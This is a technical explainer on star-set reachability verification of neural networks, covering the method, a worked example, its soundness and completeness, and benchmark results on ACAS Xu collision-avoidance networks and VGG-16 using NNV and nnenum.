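# Star-set verification of neural networks: its speed and scale, and its limits on network types, loops and properties

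## How a star-set verifier works

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show how a neural network behaves on every input in a stated set. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, it covers the whole set, even when the set is infinite because a sensor reading or a pixel's brightness can vary within a range. Much of the interest in verification comes from safety-critical engineering, such as collision avoidance for aircraft and the control of vehicles, where a rare wrong output can do serious harm.

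A star-set verifier takes a set of possible inputs, computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from them, and checks that set against a requirement. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. They borrowed the star set from Bak and Duggirala, who had used it two years earlier to analyse large linear systems. The main tool is NNV, a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University, which has a Python successor called n2v. Two other tools are nnenum, which handles ReLU networks, and StarV, which also computes probabilities.

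The networks in the 2019 paper are feedforward networks, which pass a list of numbers through a sequence of layers to produce another list. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the bias), and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The most common activation function in this literature is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A layer with input x therefore computes ReLU(Wx + b). Wx + b is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), which is easy to reason about, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

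### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs. The reachable set f(X) is the set of all outputs the network produces from inputs in X. The network is safe for X exactly when f(X) and U share no points. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) state the same condition as an implication: if x lies in X, then f(x) lies in an allowed set Y. Here U is everything outside Y.

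Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer does not change as a given input varies within a stated bound. For an image x₀ that the network labels correctly and a small number ε, X is the set of images in which every pixel is within ε of the same pixel in x₀. Y is the set of outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other label. Both sets can be written as linear inequalities, which suit star sets well.

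In practice, a verifier reads the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a VNN-LIB file describes counterexamples to the property rather than the property itself. The verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits this description, and refutes it by finding one that does.

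No known algorithm can verify every neural network quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) reduces 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, to the question of whether some valid input leads to some valid output. A fast method for all networks would therefore provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are hard. Every known verifier can be slow on some networks or leave some questions unanswered.

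### Star sets

A star set is a set written as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights must satisfy linear inequalities. Formally it is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. The centre c is a point in n-dimensional space. The matrix V has m columns v₁, …, vₘ, the generators. The predicate P is a system of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on m numbers α₁, …, αₘ, the predicate variables. The star contains every point

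x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

For instance, the square of all points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1 is a star with centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the four inequalities −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Tran and colleagues prove that a star can represent any bounded convex polyhedron.

Stars avoid the drawbacks of two older representations, zonotopes and polyhedra. A zonotope also has a centre and generators, but each weight can take any value from −1 to 1, so the shape is always symmetric about its centre. Cutting a zonotope in half usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. A polyhedron written as a list of inequalities on x itself is easy to cut but slow to multiply by a matrix. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) identify repeated conversion between the inequalities and the list of corners as a main reason their earlier polyhedron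 method did not scale. A star stores the geometry (c and V) separately from the constraints (P). Matrices act on the geometry and cuts act on the constraints, so both operations are fast.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the current version of the tool, defines a star over arrays of any shape, so x need not be a plain list of numbers. For an image, the centre and each generator are images. For a video, each generator is a video that encodes one direction in which the frames may vary. The inequalities on the predicate variables keep the same form.

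### Moving a star through a network

The verifier starts with a star for the input set and pushes it through one layer at a time.

A star-set verifier computes the affine part of a layer exactly, without optimisation. If x ranges over the star ⟨c, V, P⟩, then Wx + b ranges over the star with centre Wc + b, generators Wv₁, …, Wvₘ, and the same predicate P. This takes one matrix multiplication and adds no spurious points to the set.

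A half-space is the set of points x that satisfy one linear inequality, hᵀx ≤ g. To intersect a star with a half-space, the verifier substitutes x = c + Vα into this inequality, which gives (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc, a linear inequality on the predicate variables α. It adds this inequality to the predicate P and leaves the centre c and generators V unchanged.

To determine how a ReLU acts on a star, the verifier must find the range of the ReLU's input over that star. The i-th coordinate is an affine function of α, namely cᵢ plus the i-th row of V times α, so the verifier finds its minimum and maximum by solving two linear programs (LPs). An LP optimises a linear function under linear inequalities, and fast standard solvers exist for it. The verifier also uses an LP for the final check. It adds the inequalities of the unsafe set to those of the output star, and the solver checks whether any α satisfies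 them all. If none does, the output star and the unsafe set do not intersect, so the property holds.

Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves the star unchanged. If u ≤ 0, ReLU returns zero everywhere, so the verifier sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every generator. Both steps are exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning its input can be positive or negative over the set under study. The modes of a star-set verifier differ in how they treat unstable neurons.

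Exact reachability splits the star in two at an unstable neuron, along the plane where the neuron's input is zero. The verifier leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the negative part. The next unstable neuron may split each of these stars again. After the last layer, the union of all the stars is the exact reachable set. A network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ stars, although Tran and colleagues observe that the number is usually much smaller in practice.

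Approximate reachability keeps a single star and accepts a larger set. On a graph, ReLU between l and u is a bent line: flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rising to (u, u). The approximate mode replaces that line by the triangle with those three corners. It introduces a new predicate variable αₘ₊₁ for the neuron's output and adds three inequalities, where z is the neuron's input:

- αₘ₊₁ ≥ 0
- αₘ₊₁ ≥ z
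- αₘ₊₁ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Since z is an affine function of the existing predicate variables, all three inequalities are linear and can be added to P. The verifier then sets the old coordinate to zero and adds a generator with a 1 in that position, so that the coordinate equals αₘ₊₁. Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three inequalities, so the total grows in proportion to the network instead of doubling with each neuron. But the LPs get bigger from layer to layer, and a larger network requires more of them.

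Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) point out in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* that the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line, so it is the tightest relaxation available to a method that treats each neuron separately. Zonotope methods use a parallelogram. DeepPoly, a method from 2019, keeps only one lower and one upper bound per neuron. Methods that relax several neurons together can be tighter than the triangle, but they often need exponentially many inequalities.

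Relaxed reachability saves time by solving LPs for only some of the bounds. It estimates the others from the separate ranges of the predicate variables, ignoring the inequalities that tie those variables together. These estimates can be too wide but never too narrow. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, for networks that label every pixel of an image. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the trade-off between speed and precision. NNV's user guide, *Verification Methods*, describes 0 as full LP optimisation and 1 as none. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that the relaxed set contains the approximate set, which contains the exact set. At a setting of 0, the relaxed and approximate modes are the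 same.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1.

Suppose that an engineer wants to prove y ≤ 3.5, and then the stricter y ≤ 2.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each number. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. After ReLU, each lies in [0, 2], so their sum y lies in [0, 4], which proves neither requirement. The method ignores that both neurons depend on the same two inputs. For example, x₁ + x₂ equals 2 only at (1, 1), where x₁ − x₂ equals 0.

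A star-set verifier first represents the square as a star with centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and predicate variables α₁ and α₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the centre and generators by this matrix gives a star with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the inputs to the two neurons are z₁ = α₁ + α₂ and z₂ = α₁ − α₂. The verifier uses linear programs to confirm that each input ranges over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable.

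In approximate mode the first neuron gets a new variable α₃ with α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂ and, from the slanted side of the triangle with l = −2 and u = 2, α₃ ≤ 1 + (α₁ + α₂)/2. The second neuron gets α₄ with α₄ ≥ 0, α₄ ≥ α₁ − α₂ and α₄ ≤ 1 + (α₁ − α₂)/2. The output is y = α₃ + α₄. To find its maximum, add the two upper bounds. The α₂ terms cancel, which leaves

y ≤ 2 + α₁ ≤ 3.

The LP solver reaches this value at α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = α₄ = 1.5. The minimum is 0, for example at α₁ = −1 with the other three variables at 0. So one approximate star gives the range [0, 3] for y, which is enough to prove y ≤ 3.5 but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. Because the star still expresses both neurons in terms of the same predicate variables, it allows the cancellation that interval arithmetic could not do.

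The value 3 is an artefact of the triangles, which allow each neuron to output 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The real network outputs ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) = 2 there. A zonotope would do slightly worse on this network. Its parallelograms give the range [−1, 3], which has the same upper bound as the star's range, but a sum of ReLUs can never be as low as −1.

Exact mode instead splits the square along its diagonals, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, into four triangles. Each triangle becomes one star, on which the network is an affine function.

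| Part of the square | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| Top | ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Bottom | ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Left | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | {0} |

The union is [0, 2], the true reachable set, and it proves both requirements.

| Method | Set computed for y | Proves y ≤ 3.5 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
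| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] | No | No |
| One approximate star | [0, 3] | Yes | No |
| Four exact stars | [0, 2] | Yes | Yes |

The relaxed mode makes no difference in the first layer, because the ranges of α₁ and α₂ already give [−2, 2]. It would matter if y fed a further neuron, ReLU(y − 3.5). An LP gives 3 as the upper bound for y, so the new neuron's input is always negative and its output is zero. The range-based estimate adds the separate ranges of α₃ and α₄, both [0, 2], and gets an upper bound of 4. The verifier then treats the new neuron as unstable and adds an unnecessary variable and triangle. In a deep network, such losses of precision build up from layer to layer.

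### Soundness, completeness and the violating inputs

A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a violation. All the star modes described so far are sound, but only exact mode is complete. They are sound because each computes a set that contains every real output, so if that set avoids the unsafe region, the real outputs do too.

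In the example, approximate mode cannot settle whether y ≤ 2.5 holds. Its output set includes values above 2.5, but those values might come from the triangles rather than from the network. Tran and colleagues explain that in such cases NNV runs the network on inputs from the set to search for a counterexample. If it finds one, it reports the network as unsafe. Otherwise it returns "unknown". The search often succeeds when many inputs violate the property. It would never succeed for y ≤ 2.5, since no violation exists, and the engineer would have to switch to exact mode or divide the input set into smaller pieces.

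The method is complete only for activation functions made of straight pieces. Splitting works for ReLU because it consists of two such pieces. Antal and colleagues extend exact analysis to any activation function made of straight pieces, including step functions and a "leaky" ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero. No finite number of cuts gives an exact answer for smooth curves such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, so star-set tools approximate them.

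Soundness is also qualified, because the proofs assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run both networks and verifiers. Ladner and colleagues had to write new competition rules in 2026 for counterexamples so close to the boundary of a property that rounding decides whether they count. Rounding hardly matters when a network meets a requirement by a wide margin, but when it barely meets one, a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the code that runs.

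When a property fails, exact mode can also compute the whole set of violating inputs, which most other methods cannot do. This is possible because exact mode never adds a predicate variable, so the α in an output star is the same α that described the input. Each cut adds an inequality to the star, and these added inequalities define the part of the input set that led to it. The verifier adds the unsafe condition to those inequalities, then restores the original centre and generators. The result is a star in the input space that contains exactly the violating inputs from that part.

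The example network violates the requirement y ≤ 1.5. In the right-hand triangle y equals 2x₁, so every point there with x₁ > 0.75 is a violation. In the top triangle the violations are the points with x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, in the bottom triangle they are those with x₁ − x₂ > 1.5, and the left-hand triangle has none. The three violating regions cover about 14% of the square. An engineer can use them to see where the network fails and how much of the input range is affected, and can draw training examples from them. A single counterexample, such as (1, 0), identifies only one failing input. Approximate mode cannot produce these regions, because a point in its output star may not correspond to any real run of the network.

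### Solver-based methods and bound propagation

Solver-based methods check a property directly, without first computing a reachable set. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, looks for an input that breaks the property by fixing neurons one at a time as active or inactive. Reluplex, from 2017, is the classic example and was the baseline in the first star-set papers. Mixed-integer programming encodes the same choice for each unstable ReLU as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passes the whole network to an optimiser. Both approaches can be complete, and like exact stars they have an exponential worst case. They return a verdict and at most one counterexample at a time, whereas a reachable set, once computed, can be used to check any number of requirements on the same inputs. Bound propagation with branch and bound, the main rival today,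 carries linear bounds through the network and splits the problem only when the bounds are too loose. On the example, it can prove y ≤ 2.5 with three pieces instead of four, because the bound is already 2 where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and only the other half needs a second split. It does not need to build the exact output set, and its calculations suit graphics processors.

### What supporters and critics claim

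The original case for star sets is that the operations described above take little computation. Tran and colleagues add that the pieces of an exact computation are independent, so many processor cores can work on them in parallel, and that an engineer can plot the reachable set to see how close the network comes to unsafe outputs. On a small collision-avoidance benchmark, their exact mode, running on 90 cores, was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex. They also found their approximate sets much tighter than those of zonotopes and DeepPoly. Results like these are why the method is described as efficient and scalable.

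*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, considers which methods the particle physics laboratory could use for its own control systems. It rates reachability methods, which push a set through the network layer by layer, as more scalable than optimisation. Star-set verification belongs to this family, but the review does not assess it separately. The review also warns that on deep networks or inputs with many dimensions, reachability on its own tends to over-approximate too much to prove anything, so a method may finish on a large network and still return "unknown".

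Critics of the method name three limits. One is that it handles only some kinds of network, because someone has to work out and program a rule for how each type of layer changes a star. This objection is much weaker than it was in 2019. Tumlin and colleagues' feature list for NNV3 includes convolutional networks for images and video, recurrent networks, networks on graphs, and networks that contain differential equations. It does not include transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

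Star-set tools can directly check only a limited range of properties, because the final check compares one output set with a region bounded by linear inequalities. Many useful requirements do not fit this form. A relational property compares two or more runs of a network, or two networks, as when a loan model must give the same answer if only the applicant's sex changes. Other requirements concern a sequence of outputs over time. Part of the obstacle was the file format rather than the method. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not refer to several networks or to several applications of one network, and that version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks as well as nonlinear operations. Liu and colleagues show how engineers can also add layers to the end of a network to compute the quantity of interest, so that a complicated requirement on the old outputs becomes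 a simple one on the new output. This works as long as the verifier supports the operations in those extra layers.

The third objection is that the method does not handle loops. Fink and colleagues enter "No" for layer-by-layer propagation in the column on feedback loops. But "loop" has at least three meanings in this field, and the objection is stronger for some than for others.

A recurrent network contains a loop. It reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its internal state back to itself at the next step. The star-set operations, however, assume that data flow in one direction, from the first layer to the last. If the length of the sequence is known, it is easy to meet this assumption by unrolling the loop, which means replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. For example, ten time steps become ten consecutive copies of the same layers. The result is a deeper but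 ordinary feedforward network, and the added depth increases the number of stars or the approximation error.

A loop can also run through the physical world, where the network's output changes the physical state that determines its next input. For example, when a controller brakes, the car slows down and the sensors report a new speed. The network itself may be a simple feedforward one. To follow this closed loop, the verifier needs a model of the plant (the system under control) and must pass the set of states through the network and the plant in turn. Star sets have some advantage here. According to Tran and colleagues, whose tool has supported such systems since 2020, the same predicate variables describe both the plant's state and the network's commands, which preserves the link between the two from step to step. The "No" in the CERN review applies to the analysis of a network on its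 own. The review lists propagation over k time steps as a separate method and marks it as able to handle feedback, typically for a bounded number of steps. Proving safety for all time takes a different kind of argument, such as one based on an invariant, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside.

Finally, a system can run a network repeatedly on its own output. A language model produces one token, roughly a word or part of a word, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text until it produces a marker that ends the answer. This loop includes no physical plant, and the network itself may have no recurrence. The number of passes depends on what the model generates, so a verifier has no fixed number of network copies to unroll. A length limit would set a maximum, but each pass also ends with a choice from a list of tokens, and a tiny change in the scores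 can change that choice and all the text that follows. A set of possible inputs then leads to a branching tree of possible texts, which a single star cannot represent compactly.

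## ACAS Xu: a small network that suits star sets

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes readings about another aircraft, the intruder, and advises whether to turn. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of about 2 GB. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers compressed this table into 45 neural networks that take up about 3 MB. The compression is not exact, so a safe table does not guarantee safe networks, and the networks need to be checked too. They have been a standard test for verifiers since 2017. Ladner and colleagues report that they were still a benchmark at the 2026 competition, where NNV, n2v and nnenum all took part.

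### The networks and their properties

Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. The inputs feed into six layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, 300 in all. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

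Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the time has nine, from 0 to 100 seconds. Network 2-8, for instance, is for a previous advisory of weak left and a time of 80 seconds.

The benchmark has ten original properties. Bak and colleagues checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and each of the others on the one network it applies to.

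| Property | Situation | Requirement | Holds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict scores at most 1500 | 45 of 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear-of-conflict never has the worst score | 6 of 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Clear-of-conflict never has the best score | 42 of 45 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Clear-of-conflict never has the best score | 42 of 45 |
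| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Network 1-1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear-of-conflict | Network 1-1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Fails on 1-9 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear-of-conflict or weak left | Fails on 2-9 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Network 3-3 |
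| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear-of-conflict | Network 4-5 |

Properties 3 and 4 fail on the same three networks, 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9, but these failures may not be dangerous. The three networks are for aircraft that have at least 60 seconds of vertical separation left and no turn in progress, so advising no turn may be reasonable.

Property 3 covers every situation that satisfies these inequalities:

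- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.14
- 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200
- 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

The intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly at the aircraft. At these speeds the two would meet in under a second, so "clear of conflict" would be the wrong advice. The network violates the property when y₁, the score for clear-of-conflict, is no greater than any of the other four scores, that is, when y₁ ≤ yᵢ for i = 2 to 5. These four inequalities describe a single convex region, so a star-set verifier needs only one LP to check an output star against it.

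The small number of inputs matters even more. The input box is a star with five generators, so each LP in exact mode has only five variables, however many pieces the verifier cuts the box into. In approximate mode, the last LPs can have up to 305 variables, but the verifier processes only one star.

### The 2019 speed comparison

Tran and colleagues tested their first star-set algorithms on 17 instances, each of which checks one property on one network. One instance was for property 1, five were for property 2 and eleven were for property 3. They used an Amazon server with 96 cores and compared star sets with Reluplex, their own earlier polyhedron method, zonotopes and DeepPoly. Reluplex had a time limit of 24 hours and the polyhedron method had one hour.

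| Method | Cores | Instances proved | Average speed relative to Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Polyhedra (exact) | 90 | 10 | Slower on all ten |
| Star sets, exact | 90 | 17 | 19 times faster |
| Zonotopes | 1 | 5 | 12,734 times faster |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 6 | 150 times faster |
| Star sets, approximate | 1 | 14 | 118 times faster |

The comparison with polyhedra is the best evidence for the star set itself, because both methods are exact and both ran on 90 cores. The exact star-set method was more than 70 times faster on average, and the true figure is higher because the polyhedron method timed out on seven instances. Tran and colleagues attribute the gain to star sets being quick to multiply by a layer's weights and to cut at an unstable neuron, the two operations that exact analysis repeats most often.

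Much of the gain over Reluplex came from the extra cores. For property 3 on network 2-8, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while the exact star-set method took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on 10 cores and 31 on 90. This speedup fairly counts as an advantage of the star-set method, since Reluplex could not use more cores, but it does not show that the method needs less computation.

Approximate mode was 118 times faster on one core, typically taking about six seconds. That average includes three instances on which it returned "unknown". Zonotopes took about a tenth of a second but proved only five instances. The DeepPoly time is less informative because Tran and colleagues timed their own version of DeepPoly, written inside NNV, rather than the original tool.

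The results for property 2 need some caution because the 2019 paper lists all five instances as safe, whereas Bak and colleagues found violations on the same five networks a year later. The two papers may have stated the property differently. On property 3, where their verdicts agree, exact star sets were about 16 times faster than Reluplex on average.

Exact mode was practical because the number of stars stayed far below the theoretical maximum of 2³⁰⁰. For property 3 on network 2-8, there were 421 stars. Tran and colleagues reused them to check a different requirement on the same inputs. Sixty stars violated it, and NNV took about one second to construct the complete set of violating inputs.

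### How nnenum made exact analysis cheaper

Bak and colleagues kept the exact method but reduced the work for each piece. They implemented their changes in nnenum and measured each one on 180 instances (properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks), using a six-core laptop and a limit of ten minutes per instance.

The first change was to the order of the search. The original algorithm pushed all the pieces through one layer before starting on the next, while nnenum follows one piece all the way to the output before starting another. This raised the number of solved instances from about 90 to about 120, mainly because the tool can stop as soon as it reaches an unsafe output. It also needs less memory because it stores fewer pieces at a time.

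Most of the other changes reduce the number of LPs. Checking whether a neuron is unstable normally takes two. nnenum keeps one concrete point from inside each star and runs it through the network along with the star. If that point gives the neuron a positive input, positive values are possible, so nnenum only has to solve the LP for the minimum.

nnenum can often avoid LPs altogether by also carrying a zonotope that contains the star. Both go through the same matrix multiplications, but the zonotope leaves out the cuts, so it can be larger than the star. Finding the range of a neuron's input over a zonotope takes only a simple sum. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is stable over the star too, so nnenum solves an LP only when the range includes zero. With both the concrete point and the zonotope, nnenum solved about 145 instances.

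The zonotope becomes less useful as the cuts accumulate, so nnenum shrinks it after each cut. Bak and colleagues tried two ways to shrink it. One uses LPs to find the smallest box that fits around all the constraints on the predicate variables. The other considers only the newest constraint and needs no LP. It is less accurate but was faster overall. nnenum also finds the bounds for a whole layer before making any cuts in it. A neuron that is stable over a star is also stable over both halves, so nnenum does not have to check it again after a split.

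The effect is easy to follow on a single instance, property 3 on network 1-2. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Version | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer search | 534 |
| One piece at a time | 533 |
| LPs for minimum and maximum, instead of cutting and testing both halves | 233 |
| Concrete point inside the star | 116 |
| Zonotope around the star | 65 |
| Bounds for a whole layer at once | 50 |
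| Shrinking the zonotope after each cut | 43 |
| 12 parallel threads | 9 |

With all the changes, nnenum solved all 180 instances within the limit, the slowest in 408 seconds. On the same laptop, NNV's exact mode solved the 90 instances of properties 3 and 4 but none of the other 90. Both tools reported 338,600 pieces for property 9, which allows a direct comparison. nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576.

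A weakness remained in the 2020 version, which computed every piece even when the property was easy to prove. Property 1 requires a score of at most 1500, and on network 1-1 the score never reaches 1, so a very crude bound is enough to prove the property. Neurify, a tool that combines interval bounds with splitting, proved it in 0.1 seconds, while nnenum took 10. On network 4-6 the times were 22 and 408 seconds.

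The next version of the tool therefore tries fast over-approximations first and splits a neuron only when they fail to prove the property. *nnenum* (2021), the paper on this version, reports that the obvious way of combining the two slows verification down. Over-approximating one neuron loosens the bounds on later neurons, which causes more over-approximation there, so the error grows through the network. The combination sped up verification only after careful optimisation, and the tool was then the fastest on ACAS Xu at the 2020 competition. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum now also propagates DeepPoly-style bounds, alongside zonotopes and star sets. It remains complete because it can always fall back on splitting.

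### NNV's results in 2026

Tumlin and colleagues ran the current version of NNV on 20 instances each of properties 3 and 4, using a 24-core desktop computer and a limit of 900 seconds per instance. They ran relaxed mode at a setting of 0.5, which skips half of the LPs. They compared NNV with the interval bounds in MathWorks' verification library for MATLAB.

| Property | Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean seconds |
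|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 |
| 3 | Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | MathWorks intervals | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Exact | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 83.99 |
| 4 | Approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | MathWorks intervals | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.07 |

The mean times for exact mode must exclude timeouts, because nine runs of 900 seconds alone would bring the average over 20 instances to 405 seconds. The earlier exact results also show that each property fails on only three networks. The property therefore holds in the other 17 instances in each group, and every "unknown" or timeout among them is a failure to prove a true property.

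Approximate mode proved more instances of property 3 than exact mode did, although it is less precise. Exact mode computes the full reachable set before comparing it with the unsafe region, so its running time depends on how many pieces the network cuts the input box into, which varies greatly between networks of the same size. In the 2020 tests by Bak and colleagues, NNV's exact mode took 0.6 seconds to prove property 3 on network 5-7 and 564 seconds on network 1-1. Approximate mode needs at most 600 LPs, however many pieces there are. It succeeds when the clear-of-conflict score stays far enough from the lowest score to absorb the error from the triangles, which was the case for about half of the instances. Exact mode runs no faster when this margin is wide.

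With a longer limit, exact mode would have decided more instances than approximate mode. *NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) ran exact mode on all 90 instances of the two properties using eight cores. It decided every one, in an average of 522 seconds for property 3 and 90 seconds for property 4. Approximate mode decided 67 of the 90, in under a second each on average.

In 2020 nnenum decided the same 90 instances on a laptop in at most 12 seconds each, so the timeouts do not reflect a limit of exact star sets in general. Bak and colleagues also compared nnenum's exact analysis with NNV's approximate mode on the instances that the approximate mode could prove. The largest gap was 3.1 seconds for nnenum against 1.2 for NNV. On networks of this size, a well-optimised exact verifier therefore leaves little reason to accept an approximate answer.

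Relaxed mode helps little on ACAS Xu, where it saved between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds per instance but lost nearly all the proofs. In the 2023 results, a setting of 0.25 was enough to cut the proofs for property 3 from 29 to 8, while the average time fell only from 0.64 to 0.62 seconds. The mode is intended for much larger networks, where LPs take far more time.

The MathWorks comparison is out of date. Tumlin and colleagues used interval bounds because the 2025 version of the library had no other method for properties of this form. Its more precise method, based on DeepPoly, supported only robustness properties. MathWorks now documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation with branch and bound, and demonstrates it on ACAS Xu. The verifier is complete for ReLU networks, so MATLAB users are no longer limited to star sets or intervals.

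### Beyond five inputs

Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their optimisations to ACAS Xu, but they expect other control networks to have similar numbers of inputs and neurons. Networks that process images have many more inputs. One in the 2019 paper by Tran and colleagues has only 140 neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, but 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit. Exact mode proved this network robust when each pixel could change by up to 0.0058 on a normalised scale, but ran out of memory for larger changes. On the next network, with 250 neurons, it reached the one-hour limit. Bak and colleagues concluded that enumerating every piece is the wrong approach for large perception networks, because there are soon too many.

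Even a network with five inputs is hard to verify when the input set is large enough. Property 7 covers the whole input space of network 1-9. nnenum took 5,948 seconds and went through hundreds of millions of pieces to find a violation, while Neurify took 804 seconds. NNV's exact mode found no violation.

The networks contain only ReLU neurons in fully connected layers, so verifying them does not test whether a star-set tool can handle smooth activation functions, convolutions or attention, the central operation in transformers. The properties are also simple. Each one covers a box of inputs, or two boxes for property 6, and places linear conditions on the scores from a single run. Researchers have since written monotonicity and twin-network versions of the benchmark that compare two runs.

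Each proof also concerns a single advisory, so proving property 3 rules out one bad advisory at one moment. The aircraft then turns, the geometry changes, and the system issues a new advisory a moment later, possibly from a different one of the 45 networks. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move, and none of the ten properties describes either.

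## VGG-16: what happens when the network and its input grow

VGG-16 is a 2014 neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as bell peppers and strawberries. It has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total, while an ACAS Xu network takes five.

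The network is also a competition benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe 18 robustness problems in which the number of input values that may change ranges from one to all 150,528. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18, while NNV, n2v and nnenum entered the benchmark and solved none. Star-set verification depends much less on the number of parameters than on how many input values may change, how large the layers are and how many neurons are unstable.

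### ImageStar

VGG-16 consists mostly of convolution layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights, then adds up the products and a bias. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, and outputs a stack of 64 images of 224 by 224 values. A ReLU follows each convolution. After every two or three convolutions, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width. Three fully connected layers at the end produce the category scores.

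Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) adapted star sets to convolutional networks in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*. An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and generators are images. If one colour value may change by up to ε, the star needs one generator, which is an image with a 1 at that value's position and 0 everywhere else. The generator's predicate variable α satisfies −ε ≤ α ≤ ε.

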